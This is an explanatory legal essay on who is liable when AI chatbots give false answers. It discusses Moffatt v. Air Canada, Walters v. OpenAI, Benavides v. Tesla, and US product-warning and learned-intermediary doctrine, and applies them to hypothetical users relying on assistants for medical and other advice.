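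Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had supplied no information about how the chatbot worked. It relied on the conditions in its tariff but did not produce them, so Rivers held that it had not proved any defence in contract. The case therefore doesn't show whether a clear term, or a notice beside the chat telling customers to confirm the policy, would have changed the outcome.

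Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice if they had known they would have to pay full fare. Rivers therefore awarded the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost with taxes and charges, which Rivers put at $650.88. Adding $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The difference should have been $670.88, but the calculation contains two addition errors of $10 each.

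### Walters v. OpenAI

In the Georgia case, Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation (a false statement that damages someone's reputation). In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to ChatGPT's summary, that lawsuit accused Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with him.

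Riehl had unusually good reasons to doubt the summary. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm memo with page citations to the court's order, lists most of them. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the link to the complaint and that the suit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI's terms warned of inaccurate information. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and he had a copy of the real complaint. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports that he was also a board member of the foundation and a longtime friend of Walters. Within about 90 minutes, he had established that the accusation was false.

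On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds.

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that a statement is defamatory in Georgia only if readers could reasonably understand it "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Cason held that the summary had no defamatory meaning because "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have understood it that way. Walters had argued that users reasonably expect facts from ChatGPT because OpenAI offers it as a research tool, and that a jury should decide the point.

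Walters also failed to prove fault. He produced no evidence of the procedures that a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have followed. He argued that it was negligent to release a system known to invent things, but Cason held that this would make OpenAI liable for every error however much care it took, which is strict liability. Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. He did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert about the company's efforts to reduce such errors.

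Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. He could not get punitive damages because he had not asked for a retraction, and he could not get presumed damages, which courts sometimes award without proof of loss, because he had not proved actual malice.

Lawyers disagree about how much the warnings contributed to the first ground. The law firm Benesch reads the order as holding that OpenAI's disclaimer was enough to prevent a defamatory meaning. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, observes that if disclaimers could do that, this type of lawsuit would be pointless. Quinn Emanuel treats the disclaimer as one of four facts that mattered, along with the warning about the link, the copy of the complaint and Riehl's quick discovery of the error. The order supports the narrower reading. In a passage Goldman quotes, Cason describes a reasonable user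 "like Riehl" who knew from past experience that ChatGPT makes things up and had seen the repeated disclaimers.

### Why Riehl's case does not settle a novice's

Suppose a parent asks an assistant about a man who has offered to be treasurer of a school charity, and it answers that he once embezzled from an employer. Unlike Riehl, she has never caught an assistant inventing something, has no court papers to compare with the answer, and received no caveat about missing information. Her only warning is a general notice, which Riehl also had. A reasonable reader in her position might well believe the accusation, and the Georgia ruling does not rule that out.

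Two suits against Google, both pending in early 2026 according to Quinn Emanuel, raise the question more directly. A Minnesota solar company alleges that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI-written search summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbots invented criminal records and sexual assault accusations about him, and that members of a mothers' group relied on those claims. Google responds in his case that its tools included warnings about possible inaccuracies.

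The answer could change over time in either direction. Nataly Tedone, a reputation lawyer writing for the media-law blog Inforrm, expects that as people trust AI more, it will become harder to argue that a reasonable user would not take its output as fact. But as more people learn that assistants invent things, courts could come to expect even novices to know this, though only experienced users did in 2023.

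*Walters* is also a poor guide to reliance, because Riehl did not rely on the summary. A defamatory statement does little harm if the reader disbelieves it, so a warning that reaches the reader can protect the person accused. But a warning protects a third party from physical harm only if it changes what the user does. If the caterer reads a notice and serves the sauce anyway, the notice has not protected her guest with the nut allergy.

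The two decisions compare as follows.

| | Moffatt | Riehl |
|---|---|---|
| Who provided the answer | Air Canada, through its own chatbot | OpenAI, through a general-purpose assistant |
| Subject | The airline's own fares | A lawsuit between other parties |
| What the user knew | Nothing that cast doubt on the reply | That ChatGPT invents things and could not open this document |
| Cheapest check | One click to another Air Canada page | Reading the complaint he already had |
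| What the user did | Bought two tickets | Checked, and did not act on the summary |

Riehl and Moffatt could both have checked the answer easily, so ease of checking cannot explain why the results differ. Riehl, unlike Moffatt, had specific reasons to doubt the answer. Moffatt had also asked the company that set the fares, which is normally the best source on them, while OpenAI had no special knowledge of the lawsuit. Failing to make an easy check counts more against a user who has been given a reason to make it.

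Marta's position is somewhere between the two. Nothing in the answer looked wrong to her, and she had only a general warning. But the vendor had no special authority on her medicines, and the leaflet came from a manufacturer that did. Rivers's objection to making customers check one Air Canada source against another does not apply to Marta, because she had a better, independent source in the packet.

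### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

In England, the fullest guidance on these questions comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, and supported by the Ministry of Justice. It published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

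The Taskforce would hold a business responsible for a chatbot's false statement if the business presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf or represents that the chatbot's statements are true. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in its summary of the document that a business may make such a representation simply by putting a chatbot on its website. An English court would therefore probably agree with Rivers that Air Canada was responsible for what its chatbot told Moffatt. But someone who merely passes on information as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

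On negligence, the Taskforce looks for carelessness in how people designed, tested and deployed the system, not in the false output itself. This is harder for a claimant than the approach in *Moffatt*, where the airline lost after offering no evidence about its chatbot. A customer can use a screenshot to show that an answer was wrong, but the company holds the evidence about testing. Cason's ruling created a similar difficulty for Walters, who knew that ChatGPT invented things but could not show what OpenAI should have done differently.

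For deceit, the Taskforce would generally require that a person knew enough about what the AI would say and intended others to act on it, or was reckless about whether it was true. Few wrong answers from an assistant would meet that standard.

It matters whether the caterer is speaking for herself or passing on AI output. If she tells her guest that the sauce contains no nuts, she has made the statement her own, wherever she got it. If she says that an assistant described the sauce as nut-free and that she hasn't checked, she probably isn't responsible for the description's accuracy, though she would still be responsible for serving the sauce.

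It is less clear how the Taskforce's approach applies to a vendor. No one else takes responsibility for an assistant's answer about blood-pressure tablets, but the vendor declines in its terms to vouch for it. Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech* suggests that an organisation may also be liable where it encourages users to rely on AI output. That would make a vendor's advertising relevant as well as its terms. A company that invites people to ask what their symptoms might mean will find it harder to argue that it never took responsibility for the answer.

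## When is a warning good enough to shift responsibility to the user?

A user may also claim that the assistant was a defective product because its vendor did not warn her properly. American courts have spent decades developing rules for what counts as a proper warning, mostly in cases about tools, chemicals and drugs, but they have rarely applied those rules to a notice on an AI system. The closest case to reach a jury, *Benavides v. Tesla*, was about a partly self-driving car.

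### What the Restatements require

Under section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), sellers are strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products. Under comment j, an official note to that section, a seller who provides a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that is safe for people who follow the warning is not defective. Read literally, this protects even a company that knows most of its customers ignore the warning.

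The 1998 Restatement (Third) on products liability is stricter with companies. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them. Comment i says that no level of detail is perfect. It directs courts to consider a warning's content, how easy it is to understand, how forcefully the company expressed it, and who is likely to use the product.

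Under Comment l, a company that can reasonably design a risk out of its product must do so, and a warning that leaves much of the risk in place is no substitute. This is because users may never receive the warning, may be inattentive, or may have little motivation to follow it. Where no reasonable safer design exists, an adequate warning is normally enough.

The Supreme Court of Texas had to choose between these approaches in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez*, also in 1998. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded. A prominent label on the tyre warned against that mismatch, with a drawing of an explosion throwing a worker into the air. Despite this very clear warning, the court upheld an award to Martinez because the company could have used a stronger bead (the wire hoop in the edge of a tyre), as its competitors did.

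### What courts look for

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling in the Tesla case, collects Florida's rules on warnings. Other states word theirs differently, but courts generally expect a warning to:

- name the specific danger and how serious the harm could be
- tell the user how to avoid it
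- be forceful enough to make a reasonable person take care in proportion to the danger
- appear where the people who need it will see it, in a form they can understand

Florida courts also distinguish warnings from instructions. "Keep your hands on the wheel" is an instruction. It becomes a warning when the company also says what may happen to a driver who lets go. A company that gives only instructions has not met its duty to warn.

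A company need not warn about a danger that is obvious or that the user already knew about. Courts judge obviousness by what a reasonable person would realise, and knowledge by what the particular user actually knew. An AI vendor could argue on either ground that it owed no warning, since many people now know that chatbots make things up.

### How much detail is enough?

Wilson Hood bought a Ryobi mitre saw in Maryland in 1995. The manual and several labels carried warnings never to run it without its blade guards, and he read most of them. The next day the guards got in the way of a thick piece of wood, so he took them off and kept sawing. About twenty minutes later the blade flew off the saw, partly severing his thumb and cutting his leg. Hood said he thought the guards were meant to keep fingers and clothing away from the blade. Ryobi knew from an earlier lawsuit that a blade could come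 off, and Hood argued that the company should have told him.

The federal appeals court ruled for Ryobi in *Hood v. Ryobi America* in 1999. An extra line about detaching blades would have cost almost nothing to print, but the judges reasoned that labels become too long to read and too technical to understand when they try to cover every accident. Hood would have avoided the injury by obeying the warning he had, even though it didn't describe how the injury would happen. He also lost on the saw's design, because Maryland law did not require Ryobi to anticipate that he would disobey a clear warning. He would have had a better chance on that point under the Texas court's approach.

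*Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products*, decided in Washington, D.C. in 1988, contains the best-known statement of the case for short warnings. Robert Cotton, a construction worker, was severely burned when propane escaped from used heater cylinders with open valves and caught fire. The labels warned that the gas was flammable, but Cotton argued that they should also have mentioned explosions, valves and enclosed spaces. Judge Stephen Williams observed that, after an accident, adding a warning about that particular accident always seems to have no downside, but each extra item "dilutes the punch of every other item". The court held that the existing warning was enough.

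AI vendors can cite both cases to defend a short notice, but the comparison makes their notices look better than they are. A worker who reads "flammable" on a cylinder knows the danger and knows to keep that cylinder away from flames. Hood knew exactly which act to avoid. Marta's notice was just as short, but it didn't name a danger or an act to avoid.

*Liriano v. Hobart*, another federal appeal from 1999, suggests that a warning can be useful even when the danger is obvious. Luis Liriano was seventeen and had worked at a grocery store for about a week when he caught his hand in a meat grinder. The grinder had lost its guard while the store owned it, and there was no notice on the machine that it should have one. Its manufacturer, Hobart, argued that anyone could see that a meat grinder was dangerous. Judge Guido Calabresi accepted that, but pointed out that a warning can also tell people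 that they don't have to run the risk. He compared a road sign about a steep hill with one that also directs drivers to a detour. Liriano won, but the jury assigned only 5% of the fault to Hobart and 95% to the store, and a second jury put a third of the responsibility on Liriano himself.

Calabresi's point limits the argument that everybody knows AI makes mistakes. Marta may know that and still not think of the safer option, which is to ask a pharmacist. A notice about mistakes doesn't mention that option.

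### When promotion cancels a warning

Phyllis Stevens died of a blood disorder after her doctor prescribed Chloromycetin, an antibiotic made by Parke, Davis. The company had warned doctors of this risk in wording that met the federal regulator's requirements. But its sales force had also promoted the drug heavily, and some of its advertisements and promotional gifts did not mention the danger. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could find that this promotion had cancelled out an otherwise adequate warning.

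Stevens's doctor already knew about the drug's dangers. The court held that the company could still be liable because it had worked hard to calm doctors' fears and could foresee that they would prescribe the drug anyway. So a user who admits knowing that an assistant makes mistakes may still win an argument that the vendor overpromoted it.

The case fits some AI products better than others. A vendor that advertises its assistant for writing limericks has done little to weaken its warning about medicines. The argument that advertising weakened the warning is much stronger against a health service that invites people to ask what their symptoms might mean. A claimant would still have a stronger claim with evidence that the advertising influenced her, or people like her. Parke, Davis had aimed its campaign at the doctors who wrote the prescriptions.

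### What if nobody read it?

A claimant also has to show that a better warning would have prevented the harm. This is difficult because she has to prove how she would have reacted to a warning she never received. Many American courts therefore presume that she would have followed an adequate warning, and let the company try to prove otherwise. They derived this "heeding presumption" from comment j, reasoning that if sellers may assume that people heed warnings, a customer who received no adequate warning should benefit from the same assumption.

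The assumption may not be realistic. In *Coffman v. Keene*, a 1993 asbestos case, the Supreme Court of New Jersey acknowledged that it had little firm evidence that people behave this way. It adopted the presumption mainly to encourage companies to warn. Experiments on how people respond to AI warnings could help a vendor show that a better notice would have made no difference.

A vendor might also have records of how the particular claimant responded to earlier warnings, which saw makers seldom have. If in five earlier conversations an assistant had told Marta to consult a pharmacist, and each time she had replied that she'd already taken the tablet, her chat history would undermine any claim that a sixth warning would have stopped her.

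The presumption is less useful to someone who received a warning but never read it. In Florida, not reading the warning usually defeats a complaint about its wording, since better wording would have changed nothing. An exception applies when a fault in the warning caused the user to miss it. The district court gives the example of a vehicle built for two riders whose warning only the driver could easily see.

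This affects how a user should frame a complaint. If Marta never opened the vendor's terms, she gains little by arguing that their wording was vague, but she can argue that the vendor put an important warning where few people would find it. The notice under the chat box was in plain view, so she can only object to what it left out.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered the car within its lane and controlled its speed, up to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph, and a dashboard alert warned that cruise control would not brake while he did this. About a minute later, he was reaching down for his dropped phone when the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing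 nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or apply the emergency brakes.

McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop for stop signs, and that driving safely was his job. In three months of ownership, he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded to them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing to use Autopilot. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

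Few users would have a weaker defense than McGee. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and that he expected it to stop for a parked car. He knew he was responsible, but he still misjudged what the system could do.

#### The warnings

Tesla's manual was much more specific than the notices under AI chat boxes. It restricted Autosteer, the steering feature, to highways and limited-access roads with "a fully attentive driver". It warned that the cruise control could not detect every object and that depending on it to avoid a collision could lead to serious injury or death. Judge Beth Bloom thought these warnings appeared "accurate, clear, and unambiguous".

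McGee had never read the warnings. Tesla supplied the manual on the car's touchscreen, and an expert for the victims testified that the warnings were hard to get to. Bloom decided that a jury should consider whether McGee hadn't read them because of where Tesla put them.

Whenever he turned on Autosteer, an on-screen message told him to keep his hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over. Bloom considered such messages "more akin to instructions than warnings", because they did not mention what could happen if he disobeyed. She therefore refused to rule before trial that they were adequate, but she did not rule that they were inadequate either.

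Tesla explained the danger in a manual that McGee didn't open, while the screen he used every day showed instructions without the explanation. AI vendors split their guidance between help pages and the chat window in much the same way.

#### The marketing

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee, because everyone knows that drivers must watch the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether it was obvious that relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was dangerous. Tesla's publicity counted against it on that question. A Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had claimed that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers.

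There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's claims, though he had probably watched videos online, including one of people driving a Tesla with their hands off the wheel. Bloom held that what McGee had seen or heard did not matter to obviousness, which depends on an average consumer. A vendor's advertising could therefore affect what warning it owes a user who never saw the advertisements.

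The evidence that people were confused was incomplete. The victims' expert conceded that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. The law firm Hanson Bridgett notes that the court also criticised the victims' lawyers as "misleading" and "manipulative" for taking statements out of context.

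#### The design

The victims also claimed that Tesla should have built a safer system. Tesla told drivers in the manual not to use Autosteer on roads like Card Sound Road, but its software allowed it. According to the victims, Cadillac's rival system already blocked use on unsuitable roads. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended such limits to Tesla and other carmakers in 2017. Bloom sent this claim to the jury as well.

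Comment l addresses situations like this one, in which Tesla relied on a warning against a use that its software could arguably have blocked. OpenAI forbids people to build tools that give tailored medical advice without a professional involved, and it is doing something similar if its models will readily generate that advice.

Bloom dismissed a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation because Florida requires the claimant to have relied on the statement, and Benavides Leon and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said. But Florida courts let bystanders sue a company for failing to warn the product's user. Likewise, the wedding guest with the nut allergy could not claim to have relied on the assistant's answer, because she never saw it, but she might still argue that the vendor failed to warn the caterer.

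#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share $42.57 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) divides that share into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported before the trial that the victims had sued McGee separately and settled with him.

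The jury considered both the design and the warnings, so Tesla's 33% share of the fault doesn't measure how bad its warnings were. The result also depended on who was suing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. A driver who sued and was found more than half to blame, as this one was, would recover nothing in most states. Bystanders' claims aren't reduced in this way for the driver's carelessness.

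Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside. Its motion (Tesla, 2025) described the warnings as clear, repeated and readily accessible, and blamed the crash solely on McGee, who "neither read nor followed" them. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

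The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports Tesla in the appeal. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade groups, argues that the verdict would punish innovation. According to the brief, nobody would expect Tesla to warn drivers about speeding through a stop sign if the car had no Autopilot, so leaving the feature out would have been legally safer for the company. The brief also makes the argument from *Cotton* that warnings against commonsense risks teach people to ignore all warnings.

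One answer to the point about incentives is that a car without Autopilot doesn't lead its driver to expect that it will brake for him, so a company that creates that expectation has more to warn about. The complaint about excessive warnings is weaker here, because Bloom was concerned about where Tesla put its warnings and what the on-screen messages left out. Tesla could have addressed both concerns with one more sentence on the screen.

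The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. The Chamber urges the court to calculate the cap from Tesla's share alone, which would make the limit $127.71 million. Bloom used the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the cap.

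Tesla also relies on a Florida state case about the death of Stephen Banner, whose Model 3 drove under a truck in 2019. InsideEVs' *Judge Finds Reasonable Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew Autopilot Was Defective* reports that the trial judge allowed Banner's wife to seek punitive damages and to argue to jurors that the warnings in Tesla's manual and "clickwrap" agreement (terms that a customer accepts with a click) were inadequate. A state appeals court rejected the punitive claim in 2025, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Warnings may therefore protect a company from punitive damages even when they are not good enough to defeat a claim for compensation.

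### Grading two AI warnings

To apply these rules to an AI assistant, we first have to infer whether its answers count as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had eaten wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to warn readers that the book might be wrong. A vendor could make the same argument about a false answer. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed if they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. Marta's complaint about a missing warning could fall into either category.

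Suppose a court does treat the assistant as a product. Marta saw only a general notice that it can make mistakes. Imagine the assistant had instead told her that it was unsure whether the remedy was safe with her tablets, that a decongestant can raise blood pressure to a dangerous level, and that she should show the packet to a pharmacist before taking any. The two warnings compare as follows.

| What courts look for | General notice | Caveat in the answer |
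|---|---|---|
| Names the danger | No; any answer may be wrong | Yes; a rise in blood pressure |
| Conveys how serious it is | No | Yes |
| Tells the user how to avoid harm | At most, to check important information | Yes; ask a pharmacist first |
| Force in proportion to the danger | The same for medicines and films | Can vary with the question |
| Placed where users will see it | Yes, but easy to tune out | Yes, next to the advice |

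The general notice's only strength is its placement. If the vendor adds "check important info", the notice tells users what to do but not what could happen if they don't, as with the messages on McGee's screen. A court that followed Bloom's reasoning would probably not find this warning adequate as a matter of law, though a jury might still accept it.

The vendor's best reply is the argument for brevity in *Hood* and *Cotton*, but those judges were worried about fixed labels, which make every reader read warnings meant for other people. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so it can warn Marta about decongestants without bothering a user who asked about a film. A targeted caveat like this causes much less of the problem Williams described. The problem would return if the assistant attached caveats to everything, because users would soon skip them.

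The assistant may also be wrong without expressing doubt, which is harder for the vendor to address. Marta might then see no caveat and take that as reassurance. No vendor can flag every error, and section 2(c) requires only reasonable warnings about foreseeable risks. But a vendor can foresee that some answers about combining medicines will be wrong, even if it can't tell which. It could have the assistant refer people to a pharmacist whenever they ask whether they can take two medicines together.

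Even a good caveat might not be enough under comment l. Marta could argue that the assistant should have looked up the official leaflet before answering, or refused to give a plain yes without doing so. She would need evidence that such a design was practical and would probably have prevented her illness. If she had that evidence, the vendor could not rely on a warning as a substitute for the safer design.

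If no such design was available, and Marta had read the specific caveat and taken the remedy anyway, her position would be close to Hood's. She would have known the danger and how to avoid it, and a court would have good reason to leave most or all of the loss with her. That result is much harder to justify if her only warning was a notice that the assistant can make mistakes.

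## Can a doctor or other expert take over the company's duty to warn?

Marta bought her cold remedy off the shelf, so its manufacturer had to warn her directly, which it did in the leaflet. A doctor prescribed her blood-pressure tablets, and American law generally requires the manufacturer of a prescription drug to warn only the doctor. Courts call the doctor a learned intermediary, an expert who receives the company's warning and decides what it means for a particular patient. If the same rule applied to AI assistants, a vendor could defend against some claims by showing that it had properly warned an expert.

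### How the doctrine works

Companies must normally warn the people they can expect to use their products. The learned-intermediary doctrine is an exception, and it works in steps:

1. The manufacturer gives the prescribing doctor an adequate warning about the drug's risks.
2. The doctor weighs those risks against what she knows about the patient, and decides whether to prescribe.
3. She tells the patient about the risks that matter, and the patient agrees to the treatment or refuses it.
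4. If the patient is harmed by a risk that nobody mentioned to him, he can sue the manufacturer only if its warning to the doctor was inadequate. Otherwise his complaint is against the doctor.

Etkin and Joralemon (2026) explain in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that patients enforce the doctor's part of this arrangement through malpractice and informed consent law, while product liability law governs the manufacturer.

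The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), a federal appeal that the manufacturer lost. Cornish permanently lost part of her sight after taking Aralen, a drug used for arthritis, every day for about four years. The drug destroyed retinal cells in a small percentage of patients. Sterling added the risk to a product card for doctors in 1960 but did not write to all doctors about it until January 1963, after Cornish had stopped taking the drug.

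Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about such a rare sensitivity. Some courts had accepted this argument for products sold in shops, because a label is little use to a buyer who doesn't know she is sensitive. The Eighth Circuit replied that a doctor who knew the symptoms had an excellent chance of preventing the injury, especially if it developed slowly. So the doctor's involvement was originally a reason to require more warning from the manufacturer. Sterling also blamed Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The court held that if the company had not made reasonable efforts to warn them, it was liable "regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done". By analogy, an AI vendor that gave a hospital poor information could not avoid liability by blaming a careless doctor.

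The Fifth Circuit's *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974) gives the usual reasons for the doctrine. Prescription drugs are "esoteric in formula and varied in effect", and the doctor understands both the drug and the patient. But Wyeth lost this case too. In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Texas gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of live polio vaccine, with no doctor present. The nurse had read Wyeth's leaflet about the vaccine's dangers, but nurses at the clinic did not pass such warnings on to parents. Anita developed polio and was paralysed from the waist down, and a jury found that the vaccine had caused the disease.

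Wyeth argued that it had met its duty by warning the state health department. The court disagreed because, although a trained person had handled the vaccine and read the warning, nobody had made a medical judgment about the risks for Anita individually. Wyeth had reason to expect this, since its own expert witness agreed that people in the industry knew most children and adults got the vaccine from mass programmes or county clinics. The company therefore had to warn the families itself or make sure the health department did.

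Under section 6(d) of the Restatement (Third), a manufacturer must warn the health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. It must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that the providers will not be in that position.

The doctrine can also make it harder to prove that a better warning would have prevented the harm, because the doctor might have prescribed the treatment anyway. California's highest court eased this problem in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a medical-device case discussed by Xu (2026) in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*. A patient can now prove this by showing that the doctor would have relayed a stronger warning to the patient and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment.

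### Contraceptives and advertising

Carole MacDonald had a stroke after taking birth control pills. The manufacturer, Ortho, had warned in writing of dangerous blood clots, including clots in the brain, without using the word "stroke". In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1985), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts held that Ortho owed a warning to MacDonald as well as to her doctor, and that a jury could find the wording inadequate. The court reasoned that a healthy woman usually chooses the pill herself, with much less influence from her doctor than in the treatment of an illness, and may see the prescribing doctor only once a year.

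New Jersey's highest court made an exception for advertising in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999). Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive implant, directly to women. The court held that a company that makes direct claims to consumers about how well its drug works "should not be unqualifiedly relieved" of the duty to warn them. But it presumed that a warning was adequate if it complied with the federal regulator's requirements.

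Few courts followed *Perez*. Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007), a law firm that defends manufacturers, counted it as the only decision of its kind, while almost every state had adopted the basic doctrine. West Virginia's highest court rejected the whole doctrine in 2007, partly because of drug advertising, but the legislature restored it in 2016.

In *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), the Supreme Court of Texas declined to make an advertising exception to the rule that a drug maker can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. Patricia Hamilton's doctors had prescribed Remicade for Crohn's disease, and at the clinic she watched a video from the manufacturer that did not mention a lupus-like side effect, which she later developed. The court applied the usual rule because she and her doctor had decided on the treatment before she saw the video, and her doctors knew about the risk. It left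 open whether the rule would also protect a company that deliberately misled patients.

In most states, a company does not lose the doctrine's protection just by advertising to patients, as long as a doctor still makes the decision. For an AI vendor, the bigger problem is probably that no doctor was involved. One of the doctrine's original justifications was that warning users directly is impractical, and a vendor can't easily argue that when its product is a conversation with the user.

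### Employers and other informed buyers

Outside medicine, the sophisticated-user rule says a supplier need not warn people about a danger they should know about from their training. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to a certified air-conditioning technician who said he had been harmed by the toxic gas that a refrigerant gives off when heated. People with his certification could be expected to know about the gas, so it didn't matter whether he did.

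If a pharmacist had asked Marta's question, this rule would help the vendor only partly. Pharmacists know that decongestants can raise blood pressure, so the vendor would not have to tell them. But their training does not cover how often a particular assistant overlooks drug interactions or invents references. The vendor may be the only party that has tested for those faults, and it has little basis for assuming that experts already know about them.

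The bulk-supplier rule covers goods that a business buys in quantity, such as a tanker of solvent. The supplier cannot show a label to every worker who will use the solvent, so it may warn the employer instead if it can reasonably expect the employer to pass the warning on. California has a closely related rule for sales to well-informed companies. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), its highest court held that a supplier must have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others. Special Electric had supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, which knew a great deal about it, but Special Electric lost because it had no evidence that it had relied on that company to warn the people who handled its pipes.

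If a haulage company gives its warehouse staff an AI assistant and a worker follows its wrong answer about cleaning up battery acid, the vendor could argue that the employer knew the warehouse's hazards and was responsible for training its staff. If the contract required the employer to tell staff to verify answers, as the 2025 version of Anthropic's business terms did, the vendor would have some evidence that it relied on the employer to warn them. Under the reasoning in *Webb*, the clause would be much weaker evidence if the vendor knew that its customers generally ignored it.

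How much of the warning the vendor can leave to the employer should also depend on who controls what staff see. If staff use the vendor's own app, the vendor can easily put a warning in any answer, which a supplier of solvents cannot do. If the employer has built its own interface on top of the vendor's model, the vendor may never see what staff are shown, and its position is closer to the solvent supplier's.

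### AI behind the doctor, or in place of one

Etkin and Joralemon apply the learned-intermediary doctrine to two ways of using medical AI. In one, the AI assists a clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in a hospital's patient records. The clinician still decides what to tell the patient and what to prescribe, so the doctrine may protect the AI developer from claims that it failed to warn the patient. In the other, a chatbot advises the patient directly, and the basis for the protection "falls away" because there is no clinician in between.

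In a 2024 study, researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take the antiviral Paxlovid with verapamil, a heart and blood-pressure drug. ChatGPT wrongly replied that there was no interaction, though newer models may well get this question right. One of Paxlovid's ingredients slows the breakdown of verapamil, and the combination can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. A prescriber could have recognised the error, but a patient given the same answer would have had little reason to doubt it. In a survey of 2,406 American adults published the same year, 21.5% said they had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it.

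Etkin and Joralemon cite no decision that applies the doctrine to an AI vendor, so both halves of their analysis are predictions. The prediction about direct advice is safer because it follows from *Reyes*. They note that removing this defence does not settle whether a patient should sue for negligence, under strict product liability, or on some other basis.

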